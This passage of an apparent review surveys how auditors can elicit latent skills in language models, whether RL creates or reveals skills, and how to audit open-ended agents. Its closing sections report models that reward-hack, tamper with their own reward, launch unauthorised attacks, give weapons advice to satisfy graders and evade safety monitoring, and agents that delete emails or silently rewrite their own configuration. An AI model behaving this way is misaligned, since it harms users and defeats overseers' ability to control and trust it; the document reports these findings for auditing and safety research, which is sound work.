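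If Qwen had seen the test questions, the 13 parameters may have unlocked remembered answers instead of an ability to solve new problems. Both would be latent, but only the ability to solve new problems would be mathematical skill. To tell which was unlocked, an auditor would need to repeat the experiment with problems written after Qwen's pretraining ended.

Even if no questions leaked, training the 13 parameters may have changed the model's style more than its skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to learn to write longer solutions, which is known to help in maths. The result is relevant to whether RL creates skills or only reveals them, but it comes only from maths problems and models that could already solve most of the easier ones.

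### Elicitation without labelled answers

All these methods need someone who knows the right answers, which is a problem if the model may be better at the task than its auditors. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which fine-tunes a model on labels the model itself produced.

The method works on judgements, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. It looks for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole, using the score

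U = α × P − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If "true" and "false" follow a single idea that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, each label is easy to predict from the rest. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled "true". Without this term, the model could get a high score by labelling everything "true". α sets the balance between P and I.

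Since it would take far too long to try every set of labels, ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the labels involved to whichever consistent combination gives the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
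5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples to correct mistakes, and finally fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models that had only been pretrained. The table compares the results with those from fine-tuning on labels from outside the model.

| Task | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | Fine-tuned on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
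| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The outside labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except in the third row, where individual human annotators provided them. With plain prompts, the models scored 48% on the maths task, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on the comparison of replies. Human judges got only about 60% right on the blog posts, so the method brought out a skill that the people running the test did not have.

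The models were given no correct answers in training, so they must already have had most of what these judgements require. ICM is therefore clearer evidence of a latent skill than ordinary fine-tuning, although benchmark questions in the pretraining data could still have helped. Wen and colleagues had no access to Llama's pretraining data, but they argue that leaked answers are unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models scored poorly with plain prompts.

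ICM still needs someone to choose the task, collect examples, put the judgement into words and supply the rule for contradictions. The model must also already connect those words with the right idea. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

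Unsupervised elicitation may also find the wrong idea, which is harder for an auditor to notice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on deliberately difficult data. They replaced ICM with a procedure that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. The researchers also tried training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were safe, as might well be the case for an auditor looking for malicious code. No method was reliable across the tests. Combining several methods, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped only partly.

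On a real task beyond human ability, the auditor would have no correct answers to use to catch such a mistake. A failed run of ICM is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a skill, and a successful run needs an outside check, such as running the code that the model judged correct.

### Ranking skills by how easily they unlock

An auditor with a long list of possible skills might want to rank them by how little fine-tuning each one takes. A small study of medical facts suggests that a measurement that takes much less compute could give a first ranking. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught a Llama model the code numbers of 800 terms from a catalogue of symptoms and other signs of disease. Before fine-tuning the model, they asked it for each code 50 times and noted which ones it got right at least once.

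The model learned those codes after 2.9 passes through the training data on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. Codes it had got right in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 pass. After adjusting for how common the term and its code were in medical writing, codes that had come up at least once in the 50 samples were learned at about 2.6 times the rate of the others, averaged over all of training.

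By the end, though, the model had also learned 69.7% of the codes that it had never produced in the samples. Training probably taught it most of these, since the codes are arbitrary and the model can hardly work them out. In a similar experiment with gene terms, training on half of the codes led to correct answers for only 5.8% of the others. This suggests another way to tell teaching a skill from unlocking one. If training on some examples of a skill improves performance on very different ones, the model probably had much of the skill already, whereas arbitrary facts have to be taught one by one.

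The experiments on bits and parameters support a ranking of known tasks under a fixed training procedure. None of these studies ranked skills that the researchers had not chosen in advance, and doing so would be hard. EDL needs correct answers in a form whose probability the model can calculate, which is simple for a sum but not for a computer program, since a program can be correct in thousands of ways. EDL also covers only supervised training, so it can't yet rank skills that RL would unlock more easily.

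The machine-written tasks from Automated Capability Discovery are not ready for such a test either, because each family has too few examples and many have no answer key. Even with enough examples, fine-tuning on all 1,330 families at four data sizes, three times each, would take about 16,000 runs.

It would be more practical to sample 50 answers to every task first, then fine-tune on the tasks where the model sometimes succeeds but usually fails. The auditor should also fine-tune on a random selection of the tasks with no successes, because a model with a 1% chance of success fails 50 times in a row about 60% of the time.

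## Whether reinforcement learning reveals skills or creates them

Morris and colleagues raised a model's maths scores by training only 13 parameters with RL, which suggests that RL mostly brings out skills a model already has. If that holds generally, an auditor who has thoroughly tested a base model knows most of what its RL-trained successors can do. But auditors need to test the successors too if RL can also create skills. Researchers have argued over this since 2025, mainly using small open models and problems in maths and programming.

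### How a model learns from checked answers

The dispute is about RL with automatically checked answers, in which each attempt earns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In maths, the program checks only the final answer. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

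Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in attempts with a negative one. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most with the hardest problems, which a model would have to learn from to exceed its current limits. Rare successes help only a little, because if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a success.

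### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with the models they started from, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them in maths, programming and problems that include images.

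One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through RL on competition maths and tested it on 821 problems held out of training.

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than before. This is probably because training makes approaches that already work more common and others rarer, including some that a few problems need.

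The RL-trained models also solved very few problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US maths competition, one RL-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, another solved 20, all but one of which its starting model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the RL-trained model's solutions a high probability, although they checked this on only two problems.

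Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. The distilled model in the study beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned approaches that the base model lacked.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before RL, it solved all 29 at least once. But these problems were not very hard for the base model, which got them right in 23.5% of its attempts on average. It had failed them originally because the test used only the most probable token at each step.

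### What changes inside the model

If RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, a base model should do much better once something else supplies the timing. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building hybrids. They first sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, which can include checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that sort of reasoning. The hybrid then writes its answer as follows:

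1. The base model and the trained model each choose a next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, a classifier uses the trained model's activations to decide which kind of reasoning should come next.
4. The software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

On maths tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained model for four RL-trained models, while steering only 5–12% of tokens. They recovered 11% of the gap for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

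The hybrid also gets help from the trained model, which runs alongside the base model and marks every point where it would have written something else. The researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the trained model's choices at such points. A dozen vectors can't contain the answers to maths problems, but marking exactly where the base model is about to go wrong is a help in itself.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much a few token choices affect a model's score. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the RL-trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%.

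Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same gain without the RL-trained model. They raised the base model's probability for each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. This helped slightly on an easier maths test but brought no consistent gain on AIME, so RL must do something more selective than exaggerate the base model's existing probabilities. The 4% amounts to about 250 tokens in a typical response from the mixture. The base model might make any one of those choices by itself and still rarely make enough of them in the same attempt.

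In the runs that Du and colleagues studied, much of the early gain came from formatting, because the checker gave credit only for correct answers in a set format. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, and found that RL had mostly strengthened features for layout, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Adding these features to the starting model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the RL-trained model's 17.5%. When Du and colleagues accepted answers in any format, the starting model scored 27.5% and the RL-trained model 30.8%, so RL had added little mathematical ability.

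After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers in any format were counted, which better formatting can't explain. Du and colleagues also found features the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the RL-trained model lowered its accuracy considerably, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. An auditor who tries to bring out a skill by steering could therefore fail even when the model already has the relevant features.

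### Puzzles that the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted a task that pretraining could hardly have covered, so they invented a programming language for Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

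The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL got nowhere because every attempt scored 0, so Sun and colleagues trained the model in two stages:

1. They first rewarded each program according to the share of test cases it passed. Scores improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every case.
2. They then rewarded only programs that passed every case. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. It then shot up, and the finished model solved all of the test puzzles.

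The same approach failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a complete solution. On the original family, practice on other puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely related to the original ones. Pattern-matching puzzles worked, but puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not.

The model's early programs already passed some of the test cases, and partial credit let RL build on them. But 128 attempts per puzzle gave no sign that the model would soon solve the whole family.

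In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using tasks that each had one complication, such as gravity or a moving box. The trained model then solved 60–70% of tasks that combined two complications, which it had almost never solved before RL. It still failed at tasks that needed a completely different idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

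Cai and colleagues tried to extend what models could do on ordinary maths problems. They gave each of five models 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, ran RL, and repeated this cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting model never solved a test problem in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of them.

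This is weaker evidence about RL itself because the training used a teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends what a model can solve. Some of the 226 successes are also probably luck. A model with a 1-in-256 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, so in a second test the starting models would also have solved some problems they had failed before. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models failed on about 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

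The counts are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For one model, Cai and colleagues count 86 problems unsolved before training, but the model's benchmark scores imply 53. Another starting model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt. A score that low suggests the test setup understated the model's ability, in which case some of the improvement may come from better elicitation.

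### What pass@k can and cannot settle

Both sides rely on pass@k at large k, which counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the seven hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found sound reasoning for five, found none for one, and could not decide about the other.

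One of the two base-model solutions they showcase as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two mistakes cancel out. The model sets up the right equation but adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program has to pass every test. Guessing is a much bigger problem on multiple-choice questions. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pass@256 of 100% for a base model on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with up to ten options per question, and 90.6% after ordinary RL. Since 256 blind guesses among ten options are almost certain to include the right one, the RL-trained model may have guessed less rather than lost ability.

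Very large values of k create another problem, because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts, any model would eventually write any program. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to realistic numbers of attempts. If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts, an auditor would need about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it once, so calling the skill latent means little in practice. A claim that a base model "already has" a skill should therefore include the number of attempts the model needed.

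RL runs, however, make far more attempts than most audits. At every training step, Sun and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, which comes to about 346,000 programs in the 450 steps before the jump. They tested the starting model with only 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 puzzles. A success too rare for that test to catch could still have occurred during training.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so F followed by G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none completed a single mixed chain of two to four operations in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems.

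After identical RL, two of the models still scored zero. The third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, got 48% of the chains right on the first attempt. Qu later found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. RL probably built on those few successes, though none of the 9,600 attempts at the test problems had revealed the ability.

### Why both sides can be right

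Qu argues that whether RL creates skills has no general answer, because it depends on what the starting model can do on the task. The relevant measurements are how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to take. If both are high, RL makes existing solutions more frequent. If the model can do the steps but not combine them, RL may teach it the combination, provided some attempts succeed. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs other training first.

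In Qu's experiment, RL helped much more once a model could produce a few complete solutions. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had stayed at zero, solved 6% of the problems at the first attempt after training on 100 examples of mixed chains. RL then raised this to 45%.

Measuring the steps separately is less dependable. Some of Qu's models had learned G only as part of longer chains. They could use it in a complete solution but almost always failed when asked to do G alone. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that testing the steps is better than counting complete solutions.

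How the steps fit together also seems to matter. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that pass@k does not capture part of what a model learns from RL about combining skills in the number game Countdown. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) separates three obstacles to combining skills: longer chains of steps, switches between skills, and steps that depend on much earlier ones.

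Yao and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how long training lasts. They propose that RL first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. In a simplified form of their equation, each training step changes the score (logit) that determines an option's probability by

η × π × (r − r̄),

where η is the learning rate, π is the option's current probability, r is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward over all options. Because the change is proportional to π, options the model rarely tries hardly move.

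Suppose a model can approach a problem in three ways, and the expected reward of each is its success rate. The table leaves out the learning rate, and all the numbers are invented.

| Approach | Success rate | Probability early on | Change early on | Probability later | Change later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | 50% | +0.120 | 98% | 0 |
| Rare but better | 100% | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.005 |
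| Useless | 0% | 49% | −0.127 | 1% | −0.005 |

Early on, the usual approach gains about 16 times as fast as the better one, so the range of approaches the model uses narrows. Once the usual approach dominates, its reward is no longer above average, so it stops gaining. The better approach is then the only one still growing, and it can take over with enough further training.

This second stage depends on the rare approach succeeding more often than the usual one. If the usual approach also worked every time, the rare one would never become as common, even if other problems required it. The model also has to keep using the rare approach occasionally, which is why training that removes too much variety can stall.

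The evidence for the two stages is mostly theoretical. Yao and colleagues demonstrate them in a simulation with three options. With language models, they tested a version of GRPO that learns only from below-average attempts, which should preserve variety. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 66.7%, compared with 46.7% for both the base model and ordinary GRPO, a difference of only six problems. Their evidence about longer training comes from ProRL, a separate project that trained well past the few hundred steps of earlier studies and reported new abilities.

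Other results fit the theory loosely. Yue and colleagues saw narrowing over 450 steps, and Du and colleagues saw real gains in reasoning only with sustained training. Sun and colleagues also had to train through a long plateau, but they first had to give the model partial credit, so more steps alone would probably not have been enough.

### What to test again after RL

For a short RL run with right-or-wrong rewards, repeated sampling from the base model gives a cautious forecast of what the trained model will do reliably. The Qwen model that Yue and colleagues followed solved 69.1% of problems within 256 attempts (pass@256) before RL, but only 28.3% in a single attempt (pass@1) after it. An auditor can treat any problem the base model solves within 256 attempts as one the trained model might learn to solve reliably. The trained model will probably still be unreliable on most of these problems,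 but it is better to overestimate a dangerous skill than to underestimate it.

That forecast is much less reliable if the developer gives partial credit, trains on a planned sequence of related tasks, mixes in a stronger model's solutions, or continues training for thousands of steps. Auditors therefore need to know how the developer trained the model, and should repeat their tests, including those the base model failed completely, after any run with these features.

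To tell which of those failures deserve more attention, Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish. If a model never solves a problem alone but usually finishes from the halfway point, RL may be able to teach it to solve the whole problem. A model that fails even one step from the end is probably further from learning to do so.

The timing of repeat tests matters too. In the puzzle experiment, the success rate stayed below 1% for hundreds of steps and then rose to nearly 100%, so an audit during the plateau would soon have been out of date. The developer's reward records would show such a jump on a task used in training, but they might not show a skill that emerges as a side effect of training on a broad set of environments.

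Auditors should also test the base model. If RL narrows what a model can do, tests of the finished model alone will miss some of the base model's skills, and anyone who has the base model's weights can still use those skills.

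## Auditing agents trained by open-ended reinforcement learning

In the maths and puzzle experiments, the researchers knew what they were training the model to do. Open-ended RL trains an agent on a broad or growing set of tasks with no single intended use, so an auditor can't just test the trained task and a few similar ones. Scores on such varied tasks are hard to compare, and the agent may keep changing after the audit. It can also learn habits in training, such as cheating, and repeat them on other tasks.

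### Learning without a set task

An agent can learn skills even if nobody rewards it for any particular result. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, rewarded simulated robots only for behaving in recognisably different ways. At the start of each attempt, the program gave the agent a random skill number. A second network, the discriminator, looked at the robot's position and movement and tried to guess the number. The agent's reward was

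log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where z is the skill number, s is the robot's current state, q is the probability the discriminator gave to the right number, and p is the chance of drawing that number. With 20 skills, p is 5%. If the discriminator gives the right number a probability of 50%, the reward is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. If the state gives no clue, the reward is 0. Training also favoured random movement, which pushed the skills apart, because an erratic robot is recognisable only if the other skills keep well away from the states it visits.

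The robots learned to run, hop and flip. On two simpler control problems, some of the skills solved the standard task, although the agent had never received the reward for it. An ant-like robot learned to walk in many different curves but never in a straight line. An auditor who tested it for straight-line walking would have recorded a failure. Yet fine-tuning the robot's best skill on its standard task was faster than training a new network.

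With this method, an auditor can at least go through the skill numbers and watch what each one does, but agents trained on generated tasks have no such list. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that DeepMind trained in XLand, a 3D game world. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the other players. The goals are built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight, and these relations allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

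A program chooses the training tasks, keeping those that the agent has not yet mastered but on which it reliably beats a player making random moves. The selection changes as the agent improves, so an auditor would need the training records to know what the agent had practised.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The new version has rules that the agent may have to discover by experiment, such as that two objects are replaced by a third when they come close together. The agent, AdA, trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. A training run takes five weeks, according to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduces a simpler grid-world alternative. Few outside auditors would have the resources to repeat such a run to find out which skills arose by chance.

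### How language agents differ

Developers build today's language agents by training a pretrained model with RL in many environments, each with a task and a way to score the result. For example, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's production environments (*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, 2026).

XLand's designers could count its possible games and measure the distance between any two, because all the games use the same building blocks. It is much harder to say how far apart two software tasks are, or how much of the range of possible tasks 80 environments cover. The 18 demand scales from Zhou and colleagues could serve as a rough measure, although the team tried them only on text questions.

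Some agents also keep changing after training ends. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes add-ons that let OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, change its own prompts, memory and configuration without asking the user. An audit of such an agent has to cover these as well as the weights, and may be out of date as soon as any of them changes.

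### Making scores comparable

In the 2021 version of XLand, the reward is the number of time steps during which the agent's goal is met, up to 900. The best possible score might be 800 on one task and 20 on another, so the easy tasks dominate a simple average. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they get from the strongest combination of agents trained so far. They then report each percentile of the results, from the lowest score up to the median. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

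The following invented example shows how much this can matter.

| Task | Best known score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 (100%) | 600 (75%) |
| 2 | 500 | 500 (100%) | 400 (80%) |
| 3 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 70 (70%) |
| 4 | 40 | 0 (0%) | 24 (60%) |
| 5 | 20 | 0 (0%) | 10 (50%) |
| Average raw score | | 272 | 221 |

Agent B ranks higher than agent A, despite having a lower average, because its three lowest normalised scores are 50%, 60% and 70%, while agent A's are 0%, 0% and 60%.

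This suits a developer who wants a broadly competent agent. Stooke and colleagues ignore results above the median so that an agent can't rank highly by excelling at a few games. An auditor looking for one dangerous skill needs the results they leave out. If task 1 were breaking into a computer, agent A would be the greater concern. The auditor should normalise the scores but keep the result for every task.

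Normalised scores also depend on the agents that set the standard. The final XLand agent's median score of 112% means that it beat the reference agents on a typical task, not that it played perfectly. The 42 hand-written tasks provide a firmer figure, since the agent's average reward on them was 585 out of a possible 900, or at least 65% of the best possible result.

Scores of zero also need checking, because an auditor can mistake an impossible task for a missing skill. The final agent never scored on about 5% of the generated test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined these failures and found that the tasks were impossible. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one had a physics bug.

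### Held-out tasks

Stooke and colleagues kept both the generated and the handwritten test tasks out of training. The handwritten set is the harder test of generality because it includes games such as Capture the Flag and situations that the task generator would rarely or never produce.

AdA failed one handwritten task that human players could do, in which the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so a test set from XLand's task generator would hardly have revealed the gap.

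A low score on a held-out task is also weak evidence that an agent is far from learning the skill. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on new tasks for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its scores often rose dramatically, while agents trained from scratch for as long often failed completely.

Holding out single tasks is probably not enough for language agents, because two tasks in the same environment can be nearly identical. Holding out whole families of environments, such as all those that involve computer networks, would be better. The developer has to reserve these families before training starts. An auditor who arrives later can write new ones, but can't rule out that the model has practised something similar.

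### Speed of adaptation

AdA gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between them. The team measured its score on the last trial as the number of trials rose from 1 to 13. The score with one trial shows what the agent can do immediately, and the improvement with more trials shows how well it adapts. The team reported each score as a share of what AdA achieved after fine-tuning on the test tasks, so the results also show how much further training could improve the agent.

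More trials improved AdA's score on over 80% of the generated test tasks. On 30 handwritten tasks, it improved about as fast as human players or faster, although the players complained of lag.

With only one trial, AdA did no better than an agent trained without repeated trials. A single-trial audit would have rated the two as equal and missed AdA's main ability. Larger versions of AdA also gained more from extra trials, so single-trial audits understate the advantage of a larger model.

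Pass@k assumes independent attempts, but an agent that remembers its earlier attempts can learn from them. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on its first attempt, and learning from failure raises its chance to 15% on the second and 40% on the third. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60), or about 52%. If the auditor wipes the agent's memory after each attempt, the chance is only 14%. Auditors should therefore test language agents both with and without memory of earlier attempts, at least when real users would let the agent keep its notes.

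### What open-endedness means for an auditor

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a series of outputs, which for AdA could be its successive checkpoints. The observer studies the first t outputs and then predicts a later one, T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

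- **Novelty:** for any t and any later output T, there is an even later output T′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** studying more of the series always improves the prediction of a given output, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because having seen the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

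An auditor who tests a checkpoint and never returns has fixed t. Novelty then guarantees that some later checkpoint will be harder to predict than the next one, another will be harder still, and so on without end. If the auditor returns and studies the checkpoints up to t′, learnability guarantees a smaller prediction error on every checkpoint after t′ than if the auditor had stopped at t.

The definition does not determine how large the errors become or how often to repeat the audit. Errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on keep rising but never reach 2. If the error is T − t, an auditor who returns every ten checkpoints will never be off by more than 10. If the error is instead T² − t², which also meets both conditions, the same schedule gives an error of up to 300 after an audit at checkpoint 10 and up to 2,100 after an audit at checkpoint 100. The auditor would have to return more and more often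 to keep the maximum error from growing.

An auditor could find out which case applies by writing down predictions before each round of tests. If the predictions get worse while the interval stays the same, the interval is too long.

Real systems meet the definition only for a while. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training. A system can also stop being learnable if it becomes too advanced for the observer to understand, so that further observation no longer helps. Even when the observer can predict a system well, the search may be incomplete. Amateurs can learn the simple strategies that beat some superhuman Go programs, which Hughes and colleagues use to show that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage".

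### The case for putting safety first

Sheth and colleagues use the same definition to argue that researchers should deal with the risks of open-ended agents before anyone deploys them widely. They ran no experiments, so they support their claims about each risk with argument, reported incidents or other people's research.

| Risk | Main support | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable behaviour | The definition of novelty, and one reported incident | Monitoring by people and by other AI systems throughout the run |
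| Loss of control as the agent and its environment change | Argument | Exploring only near known safe behaviour; limits on how fast outputs change |
| Drifting values | Argument, a comparison with evolution, and reported incidents | Alignment training that continues as the agent changes |
| Results that are hard to trace or reproduce | Argument and earlier research on evolutionary search | Readable records of the agent's reasoning |
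| Wasted resources | A mathematical search that needed about a million iterations | Spending limits that adapt during the run |
| Harm to society | Historical comparison, and research in which models learned to mislead evaluators | Mandatory audits and public consultation |
| A trade-off between speed, novelty and safety | Argument, and the rapid growth of OpenClaw | An explicit choice for each application |

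The argument that open-ended agents will stay unpredictable is close to circular. An agent that stops surprising its observers is by definition no longer open-ended, so the definition can't show that any real agent will stay unpredictable.

In the incident they cite, an OpenClaw agent with access to a real inbox lost an instruction to ask before acting when it compressed its memory, and then began deleting emails. This shows something narrower, since an agent with one fixed task could fail in the same way. In a second, more relevant report, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

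Sheth and colleagues also describe how a safety check can become outdated when one output passes but a later one exceeds the acceptable risk. They accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply such alignment failures. If an auditor's prediction error grows, that is therefore a reason to test the agent again, but not evidence that the agent has become more dangerous.

The remedies are research proposals, many of them adapted from methods for agents with fixed tasks. The most useful for auditors are changing the tests as the agent changes and red-teaming the whole training process instead of one finished model.

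### Habits that carry over

The experimental evidence on habits learned in RL is better. One such habit is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. A developer with many environments will probably have some that reward it by mistake, so an auditor needs to know whether a model that cheats in those environments will also misbehave elsewhere.

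In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training a model on a narrow task can lead to harmful behaviour well outside it, an effect called "emergent misalignment". They trained models on synthetic documents and by RL in the company's real coding environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the emergent misalignment in their results as strong and consistent. Its own experiment used RL without the documents and produced much less carry-over. The model learned to cheat in some contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The documents may explain the difference, though the two studies could also have differed in other important ways.

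Qi and colleagues chose their 80 environments because they knew a model could cheat in them. Before training in these environments, the model never launched an unauthorised attack in simulated security tests. Afterwards, it did so in all their simulations of recent real incidents, in one case after describing the target as real. This shows that the behaviour was widespread across scenarios, but not how often it occurred in each. The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to give advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and to evade safety monitoring.

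When there was no obvious grader, however, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. The results of the two later experiments are therefore more similar than they first appear. Both models mainly pursued success on the immediate task, though the one Qi and colleagues trained went to far greater lengths to achieve it.

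Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking contributed to the recent incidents. But comparing one model before and after training can't separate the effect of cheating from that of so much extra RL. Separating them would require a second model, trained for just as long in environments that don't reward cheating.

They also found that the usual alignment tests gave little sign of the problem. Anthropic has had the same difficulty outside the laboratory. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it said that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which tests whether a model will honestly report failure.

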